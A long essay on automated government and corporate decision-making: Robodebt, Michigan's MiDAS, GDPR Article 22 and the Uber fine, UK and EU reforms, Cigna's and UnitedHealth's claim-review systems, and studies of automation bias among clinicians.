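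The inquiry made public documents that allowed claimants to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt demand contributed to the death. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Most can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

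The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. According to Carney's figures, most of that was debts the government refunded or wrote off. It had no right to that money, so the total overstates the scheme's cost to taxpayers.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit such systems. Carney finds that the government has since restored adequate routes for individual appeals. But a legal framework for automated decisions was still only a commitment in July 2026. In August 2025, the Ombudsman found that automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments didn't match the law. The employment department has since promised to involve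 a public servant in every such penalty.

### What volume does to an error

If 5% of decisions are wrong, a system that decides 20,000 cases a year makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and one that decides 20,000 a week makes 52,000. The risk of error in each case is the same in both systems, but the state reaches far more people with the faster one, as Huq observed of cheap decisions.

The error rate is also unlikely to stay at 5%. The old process selected the riskiest files, so reviewing the rest meant writing to people who were less likely to owe anything. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong among the riskiest 20,000 files and 15% among the other 280,000. Reviewing everyone then produces 43,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. The Royal Commission also thought that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Further letters would therefore recover less money and wrongly accuse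 more people, but they cost so little to send that the department had little financial reason to stop.

When many decisions share a source of error, the worst outcome is much worse. If a hundred officials make unrelated mistakes in 5% of 100,000 files, the total will be close to 5,000. If all the files depend on one rule that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. A government might reasonably accept the first risk but not the second.

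One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can fix every case, but Robodebt's victims went years without that benefit. Carney reports that Australian welfare departments have often treated tribunal rulings as applying only to the facts of one case. Someone who won at the tribunal could escape her own debt while the system kept averaging other people's pay.

Volume also overwhelms the people who could correct mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of each week's letters lead to a wrong debt and that staff can correct 600 a week. After a year, 20,800 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 35 weeks. Under the old system, there would have been about 19 mistakes a week, and the same staff could have corrected them in a morning. Glenn reports that the number of people contacting the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose by 87% between July 2016 and January 2017, and that callers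 to the department's general lines faced long waits.

Debt collection continued in the meantime. Ms G, whose case Glenn also describes, wrote to the department that she had received the debt notice a few days before giving birth, and that her newborn was then ill in hospital. By the time she could deal with the notice, the department had automatically passed the debt to a collection agency. When she provided payslips, the debt fell from $2,914.20 to $610.07. A right to have a person correct a mistake is worth less if the system makes so many mistakes that staff cannot get to each one in time.

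Nobody knows Robodebt's true error rate. The department told the Ombudsman that it had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low. Critics often cited 20%, but Glenn explains that this was the share of people who were found to owe nothing after explaining a discrepancy, and that the share had been similar under the manual system. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. This is a weak kind of accuracy, because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have revealed its errors.

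### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it to operate without human oversight. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong. Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applied to decisions made by the computer.

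Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefits fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). At an error rate of 93%, that figure implies a review of about 22,000 cases, so the rate may not hold for cases outside the review. Many of the accused also had little chance to defend themselves. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

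An accusation of fraud is more serious than a demand for repayment because it alleges dishonesty. The system's 93% error rate would have been indefensible even at 20 cases a year. Volume matters because it allowed the agency to accuse thousands of people before anyone stopped it. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a state court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each. They were about one in seven of those the review found innocent.

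### Bad rules or bad machines

RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who argues that people misjudged the machine's limits and that the machine itself did not fail. There is good evidence for this defence. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and they too relied on the tax record when people didn't respond. A clerk who averages $13,000 over 26 fortnights gets the same $500 as the computer. If an official had signed every averaged debt, 433,000 people would have had a human decision but still received the same unlawful demand. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would have served them better, because it would have ruled out averaging.

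However, the department chose the averaging rule and the software together. Meers and colleagues call the use of averaged data "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain fortnightly payroll records. Averaging had been a last resort when people did the work, but it became the standard method because software could apply it without help.

Staff also made a difference under the bad rule. Glenn notes that everyone who responded during the manual phase spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and tell them what to do. By contrast, iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission calling the automation "extremely rigid". But the officers could do nothing for people who never replied, who were the most likely to have their pay averaged.

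Making the rule lawful would not have solved the problem. Carney imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and doubts that anything other than a change of government would have stopped it under the old system of appeals and oversight. If Parliament had authorised averaging, Mr S would still have received a bill for benefits he had needed and properly claimed.

The defence is more persuasive for systems an agency might build now. In 2016 the department could automate the arithmetic much more easily than the investigation. Current AI models can read payslips and bank statements, draft a request to an employer and ask someone when a job ended, so an agency could automate the enquiries that officers used to make instead of dropping them. It would still need people to handle disputes and a limit on how many letters it sends before it knows the system works.

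### Whose time the department saved

During the manual phase, before the online system existed, staff processed five times the old yearly number of cases. The department may have assigned more people to the work, but much of the increase probably came from doing less work on each case. Of the four main sources of efficiency Glenn lists, automatic letters and online calculation saved labour. The other two, no longer asking employers for records and having recipients enter their own data, mostly shifted work to the recipients.

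Suppose an officer needs three hours to establish what someone earned, and a recipient, who has no legal powers and has never used the system, needs ten. If 40% of people respond, as in the 2015 trials, recipients spend an average of four hours per letter sent, one hour more than the department saves. The 60% who don't respond spend no time, but some of them pay a debt they don't owe. At this response rate, the change saves labour overall only if the people who respond need less than seven and a half hours each.

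The department's budget didn't include those hours. According to research cited by Carney, such burdens are likely to fall most heavily on people who know least about how the bureaucracy works and are least confident in dealing with it.

The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, but most of this was money it planned to recover through Robodebt rather than savings on wages. A false debt that somebody paid therefore counted as a saving, just like a real one, and correcting it made the scheme look less efficient. When an agency argues, under a test like *Mathews*, that a safeguard costs too much, it should not be able to count money that nobody owed as part of that cost.

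A fairer calculation would include recipients' time in the department's costs. At $40 an hour, the four hours a recipient spends on each letter would cost $160, or about $125 million for the 783,000 reviews planned in 2016–17. If the department had to pay for that time, asking the employer would often have been cheaper.

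## Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The Federal Court objected to Robodebt's use of averaging, and its objection would have applied equally if a clerk had done the averaging. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, instead addresses the machine's role in a decision. It generally bars companies and public bodies from leaving a decision that seriously affects someone entirely to a machine, even one that applies a lawful rule correctly.

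### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the rule to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. In 1995 an EU directive extended this into a general right against automated decisions about individuals. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously enough.

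The rule applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

Article 22's condition about significant effects already excludes many cases in which human review would be far too expensive. A video site that recommends films to a million people a minute could never employ enough staff to check its choices, but the rule doesn't require it to, because a dull recommendation does nobody serious harm. Anyone who argues that Article 22 is unworkable at scale therefore has to point to decisions that are both numerous and significant in their effects.

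The word "solely" is harder to apply. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". This largely answers Huq's point that people are involved in every system, because an engineer who set a threshold last year has not reviewed this year's case. But regulators can't tell from this requirement how to recognise a token review, and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that reviewers may lack the time or skills to do more than approve the machine's proposal.

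The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, rather than as a right to object. If people only had a right to object, a company could automate every decision and provide a person for the few who complain. The prohibition costs companies far more, because it requires human work on every significant decision that no exception covers.

### What "necessary" means

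The rule has three exceptions. A company may leave the decision to a machine if the person gives explicit consent, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with her. When the company relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

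Efficiency can be a reason for using any of these exceptions. A legislature may authorise machine decisions because they are cheap. A customer may consent because she would rather have a machine's answer today than an officer's answer next week. The machine's speed then benefits the person whose right is at stake, which makes it a better reason than saving the company money. But if the company caused the delay by employing one officer for 100,000 customers, her consent would carry much less weight.

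The contract exception matters most for the efficiency gap, because a company can rely on it without the customer's consent or the legislature's authorization. Whether it applies depends largely on whether using a machine is necessary or merely convenient.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year for loans of €5,000 and approves 60,000. A loan officer spends 20 minutes on each application, at a cost of €15. Human decisions would cost €1.5 million a year, or €25 for each loan made. Automation would save nearly all of that, but €25 is only half a percent of the amount lent, and banks made loans of this size long before they had computers, so automation here is convenient rather than necessary. With ten million applications, the total would rise to €150 million, but the cost per loan would still be €25. A large volume of cases doesn't make automation necessary if the lender's income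 grows with it.

The calculation changes when the loan is small. If a shop sells €50 shoes on credit, €25 of human work would use up half the price, and few customers would wait 20 minutes at the checkout. The machine makes possible a contract that nobody would otherwise offer. Refusing such a small loan may also not be serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

Volume matters more when applications greatly outnumber contracts. If 50,000 people apply for one job and a manager spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. An automated decision is much closer to necessary in that case. The employer might still have other options, such as closing the advert after the first thousand applications, though this would favour people who happened to see it early.

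So far, "necessary" has meant that the company couldn't reasonably make the contract without the machine. But the GDPR requires the *decision* to be necessary for the contract, which allows a much looser reading. Every lender has to decide whether to lend. If only the decision has to be necessary, and not its automation, the exception covers almost everything a company decides about its customers, and the lender never has to explain why a loan officer couldn't decide instead.

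### When a credit score is the decision

A company that wants to avoid Article 22 may say that its machine only gives advice. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, produces scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and lenders use the scores to decide who gets a loan. After a lender refused someone, a dispute about the score reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. But if the lender could answer that an employee had considered the application, the applicant would have no automated decision to challenge at either company.

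The court closed this gap in December 2023. As Rijo explains, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A credit bureau can therefore fall under Article 22 even though it doesn't lend money.

The test depends on how the lender behaves. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 95 of every 100 applicants who score below 40 and 5 of every 100 who score above it. Even though someone signs each refusal, the score has settled nearly all of them. If the staff refused 60 of the low scorers and 20 of the high scorers, the score would matter less, and it would be harder to say whether the bank draws on it strongly. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had a similar difficulty with its ban on treating a risk score as "the determinative factor", but the European test at least treats reliance as a matter of degree.

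The ruling also places responsibility where an hour of human work can do the most good. If a bureau has recorded a debt that someone never owed, and 200 lenders use its score, a half-hour check by each lender would take 100 hours in total. The bureau could correct the record once in half an hour. Efficiency is therefore an argument for human review in this case, and it helps to decide who should provide it. The bureau's employee would be less useful to an applicant whose record was correct but who had just started a better-paid job, because assessing the new income is up to the lender.

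A person also needs to know how the machine reached its result. In February 2025 the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to withhold this information as a trade secret must put that claim before a court or the competent authority. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information. The rule would have helped Eric Loomis and the Houston teachers, who couldn't examine the formulas that scored them.

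### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the €824,990,000 fine on Uber that the Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026. The authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, which left drivers without their income before anyone had looked at their case, and for telling drivers too little about how this worked. The case began in France, where a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 drivers. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

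According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" and considered the effect on drivers significant because someone with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money.

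Passengers had given the ratings, and Uber's staff had presumably chosen the threshold, so people had influenced every deactivation. The regulator evidently didn't think this was enough. A passenger who gives two stars is not deciding whether the driver should keep working, and may not know that the rating could lead to deactivation.

The regulator also did not have to show that Uber had deactivated the wrong people. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences". *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes her as adding that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Her objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake, and she doesn't weigh it against the time the software saved.

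Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Uber considers the fine disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected, and says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

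That number may help Uber argue for a smaller fine, but it would also defeat any claim that human review was impractical. Spending an hour on each of the 126 drivers would have taken one manager a little over three weeks and, at €50 an hour, cost €6,300.

Uber has a better argument from speed when it suspects fraud, such as a driver taking needless detours to raise the fare. If the software flags ten drivers, eight might each be overcharging passengers by €100 a day, while the other two are honest and earn €150 a day each. If nobody reviews the cases for a day, suspending all ten saves passengers €800 and costs the honest drivers €300. But if drivers work ten hours a day and a person reviews the cases within an hour, waiting for the review costs passengers at most €80, and suspending everyone until then costs the honest drivers at most €30. When reviews are quick, it therefore matters much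 less whether the suspension or the review comes first. Speed may justify an automatic suspension, but only until a person can review the case.

A current AI model could do that review in seconds. It could ask the driver about the detour, find out that the police had closed a road, and restore the account. This would remove most of the harm to honest drivers, but a suspension the model upheld would still be a solely automated decision. Verdier's principle would require a person to review the suspension even where the driver had nothing practical to gain from it.

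The regulator based the fine on a share of Uber's turnover, not on what the company had saved. Rijo calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. If a half-hour review costs €25, the fine would pay for almost 33 million reviews. Even if efficiency has no weight in the legal argument, a fine that large gives a company a financial reason to employ a few reviewers, because they cost very little compared with the risk of another fine.

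Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final ruling. Sterling notes that companies often get fines like this reduced or overturned after years of litigation. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Britain's new default and the EU's proposal

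The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now leave most significant decisions to a machine without relying on one of the three exceptions, although it must provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data remain under tighter limits.

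A British company therefore doesn't have to show that automation is necessary, or even that it saves money. The law still provides for human judgment, but usually after the decision. In *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court held that this was too late for a welfare recipient, and the same concern applies to anyone who lives on income that an automated decision takes away. A driver who earns £150 a day and spends ten working days without work while waiting for a reviewer loses £1,500, and she may not get it back even if she wins. If the reviewer answers within an hour, she loses very little. The British rule could protect people almost as well as a prohibition if organisations have to review cases quickly.

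In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Under that wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if it could reach the decision "otherwise than by solely automated means". According to the accompanying recital, a paragraph that explains the law's purpose, the exception would apply even when a human could make the decision. The recital adds that a company with several equally effective automated systems should choose the less intrusive one. It compares only automated systems, so a human decision never counts as the less intrusive option.

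The Commission would also replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement of when they are allowed. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle. The two forms are logically close, because allowing decisions only if one of three conditions holds rules out the same decisions as prohibiting them unless one holds. The new wording on necessity would probably change more in practice, because it adopts the looser reading of the contract exception. Under that reading, the lender with €5,000 loans could automate every decision, and so could a lender with ten applicants a year and an idle loan officer. Customers would keep the right to human intervention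 afterwards, because the Commission would leave that paragraph unchanged.

The stated reason for the change is "greater legal certainty", not efficiency. But the preamble to the whole package, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), refers to competitiveness and to cutting "administrative compliance costs in particular for businesses". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that supporters present the package as saving €5 billion by 2029.

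Legal certainty is a fair reason to settle on one reading of an ambiguous word, but it doesn't explain why the Commission chose this one. The law would be just as certain if it said that a company may use the machine only when a human decision would be impractical. The Commission needs another reason to prefer the looser version, and the most obvious one in its preamble is lower costs for business. If that is the reason, the Commission has given efficiency a good deal of weight without saying how much a human decision is worth to the person who loses it. It has also spared companies from having to argue for efficiency themselves, because the new wording wouldn't require them to show how much it costs to employ a loan officer.

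The change may never become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text, in February, appeared to have removed it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position, and that talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own, which is due in February 2027. The current Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

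### A new human right or a failed one

The British change shows how easily a legislature can weaken an ordinary legal right. Parliament loosened the rule with a single statute and could tighten it again with another. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that the right to a human decision is on its way to becoming a human right, which would be more durable. Such a right would belong to everyone, and states would have to respect it themselves and protect it against companies.

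In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany finds it hard to derive a right to a human decision from existing rights such as privacy or due process, so it would have to be a new right. Shany says new human rights have usually gained acceptance through moral claims, an analysis of the problem that includes its costs and benefits, and broad political support. Lawmakers have already made moral claims that machine decisions can be arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody is accountable for them, that the people affected can't take part, and that a system without empathy treats people as their "data shadows". Political support is also growing. China's 2021 privacy law lets people reject some solely automated decisions, and an African Union treaty with a similar right came into force in June 2023.

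Lawmakers point to how quickly AI develops and how many areas of life it reaches. The machine's capacity is therefore part of the argument for a right to a human decision, which is consistent with what happened in Robodebt.

Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, describes these criteria as mostly an account of how lawmakers have justified new rights, not a test of whether they should create them. A critic such as Huq could accept that many governments have endorsed the right and still think them mistaken. The texts also differ on what people are entitled to. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty, prohibits solely automated decisions about someone "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It was seven ratifications short of taking effect when Shany wrote in December 2023. An AI system that interviews a claimant and responds to her answers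 might satisfy that wording, but it would not satisfy Article 22.

Recognizing the right to a human decision as a human right wouldn't exclude efficiency either. Shany points out that states can restrict most human rights to protect other people's rights or important public interests. A government with a large backlog could argue that machine decisions protect the people who are waiting. But it would have to show that the restriction was justified, whereas under the British statute a company can automate without giving any reason.

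Adam-Prassl thinks the right in Article 22 may no longer suit "high-dimensional" decisions, in which a machine combines a very large number of factors. A reviewer can check whether a driver took a detour, but can't easily check a score based on 5,000 details of how she drives. Adam-Prassl therefore proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop" in addition to, or instead of, having a person in the loop.

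For Uber's drivers, that might mean negotiating the minimum rating with the company before the software applied it, contesting a deactivation afterwards, and having an independent body examine the pattern of deactivations. Some of this work would not grow with the number of drivers. If 20 people spend 50 hours each negotiating the minimum rating, those 1,000 hours cover every driver on the platform. Negotiation could also achieve more than a reviewer who has to apply an unfair minimum. But a driver whose ratings fell because passengers disliked his accent would still need someone to consider his own case, so drivers must also be able to contest a deactivation.

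The Uber case partly supports Adam-Prassl. The drivers complained in 2020 and the regulator announced its fine six years later. The fine doesn't compensate them, so they may need a class action. A right that takes this long to enforce is of little use to someone who can't pay this month's rent.

The case also shows that the present rule may be easier to enforce than the alternatives. To find a violation, the regulator had to establish that nobody had looked at the drivers' cases, but it didn't have to measure the software's error rate or prove that another threshold would have been fairer. Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine would require such evidence, and the company would hold most of it. The present rule becomes much harder to enforce once a company hires someone to approve the machine's proposals, because the regulator then has to find out how much time that person spends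 on each case and how often they change the result.

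## Health insurance claims and the hurried human reviewer

In the fall of 2021, a blood test showed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his company's health insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying that the test was not medically necessary. The refusal letter carried the signature of a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. A human had formally made the decision, but ProPublica reported in 2023 that this director had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

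### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees said directors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Company records that ProPublica reviewed showed directors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

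At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one doctor's work. Cigna's method saved 24,900 of those hours, 99.6% of what a machine working alone would have saved, while a doctor still signed every refusal.

The time a reviewer spends on a claim also protects the patient. Most people can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, which isn't enough to learn why a doctor ordered a test. The more review time an insurer saves, the less a right to a human decision protects patients.

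Cigna (2023) said the reporting was inaccurate and described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and that nobody loses treatment, because the review happens after the treatment. A doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused service. Cigna also said that the process involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm". Someone with an unpaid bill has the same reason to want a doctor to read the file whether a lookup table or a neural network flagged the claim.

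The 94% figure is a better defence. If it held during those two months, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims, and spending five minutes on each claim would have taken more than 400,000 hours. Almost nobody would want a doctor to study a claim that the insurer is about to pay. Like the bail rule that required a judge only before someone was jailed, PxDx reserves human time for the people who stand to lose, but it protects them only if somebody takes the time to review their claims.

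### The claims Cigna used to pay

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that insurers often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. Before an ordinary refusal, a nurse and then a medical director review the claim, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars. Without PxDx, the claims it was used to refuse would therefore have been paid more often than carefully reviewed.

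In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a full review cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on each refusal. Refusing these claims made financial sense only once a refusal cost almost nothing. Huq predicted this effect when he observed that machines lower the cost of each additional use of a power.

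If the law required a full review, Cigna would probably go back to paying many of these bills. That would help the patients, but it would cost money. Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and Muney says the list screens out tests that are useless or even harmful. If most of the refused nerve tests were unnecessary, a rule that protected a few patients would also make everyone else pay for waste.

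A shorter review might avoid this. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, or about 9% of the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test. Reviewing all 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million, while the refusals would save $40.5 million if the average one saved $135. Real review would therefore eliminate nearly all of the time savings but much less of the financial savings. Muney objected that reviewing each refusal would mean hiring many more medical directors and said, "It's not efficient." That is true of the time required, but it doesn't show that Cigna couldn't afford the reviews.

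### Pushing the button

Under California law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. Patients who sued Cigna argued that its use of PxDx broke this rule and the terms of their own plans, which promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its medical directors do make the decisions, because they use the system.

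In March 2025 a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that Cigna could not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and it dismissed some of their claims. Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used PxDx on their bills and they offered none in reply. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties were still taking depositions in August 2026, and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

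The judge also noticed that under California's rule, nobody can buy a cheaper policy that lets a machine decide medical necessity, though a healthy 25-year-old might sensibly accept machine decisions to save $10 a month. The best reply is that many Americans don't choose their insurer. When an employer picks a cheaper plan, it keeps part of the saving, but its employees are the ones whose claims may be refused.

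California has since made the rule more specific. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, an AI tool may not refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history. This requirement is harder to satisfy with a signature alone than a rule that only specifies who must sign, because a reviewer cannot consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds.

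### A forecast with a target attached

If ProPublica's sources are right, Cigna's doctors lacked time and information. A reviewer also needs authority, which is the main issue in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public insurance program for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to forecast how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, by comparing that patient with similar ones.

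Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices, also cites internal documents, reported by the news site STAT, showing that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

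More time doesn't help a reviewer who gets into trouble for disagreeing with the forecast. If a reviewer has 25 patients with a forecast of 20 days each, the total is 500 days and the margin is five days. One patient who needs an extra week would exceed that margin, however long the reviewer spent on the file.

UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. The company says that about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other coordinators may approve coverage but not refuse it. Only a physician may refuse it, after individually reviewing the patient's clinical information, and naviHealth has about 122 physicians for this work. If the system works this way, the complaint from Lokken's family is mainly about a doctor's judgment rather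 than the machine.

No court has decided which account is true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) held that federal law displaced most of the patients' claims. It let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because the insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the same court's *Order* (2026) required the company to produce documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment, and about how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of new management, or show how many refusals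 were wrong. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

The patients' way of calculating their loss treats human review as part of what they bought, separate from accuracy. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members paid premiums partly for a promised review of their claims, and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. If that review was worth $3 a month, a member lost $36 a year even if the machine decided every claim correctly. The complaint is limited, however, because an insurer could meet it by promising less and charging $3 a month less, at least where the law allows.

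The agency that runs Medicare addressed part of the problem in February 2024, when it issued guidance allowing private plans to use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but not to end care based on that prediction alone. In January 2026 the agency began its own trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which a provider asks for approval before treatment. The trial, called WISeR, covers selected services in six states. Technology companies use AI to help assess the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny coverage.

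The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, refusing a $1,500 procedure would earn a company $150. If a clinician who costs $150 an hour spent ten minutes on the review, the company would make $125 on a refusal and lose $25 on an approval. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, which should reduce the incentive to refuse, but a rule that gives the reviewer enough time doesn't remove it.

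### Whether the reviewer catches the mistake

Giving a reviewer time and authority doesn't guarantee better decisions, because automation bias can lead even careful experts to trust a machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

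An explanation from the machine may not help the reviewer much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing trouble. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% correct. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced this to 62%. Adding an explanation that showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on raised it only to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both experiments used deliberate errors, so they show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would receive it.

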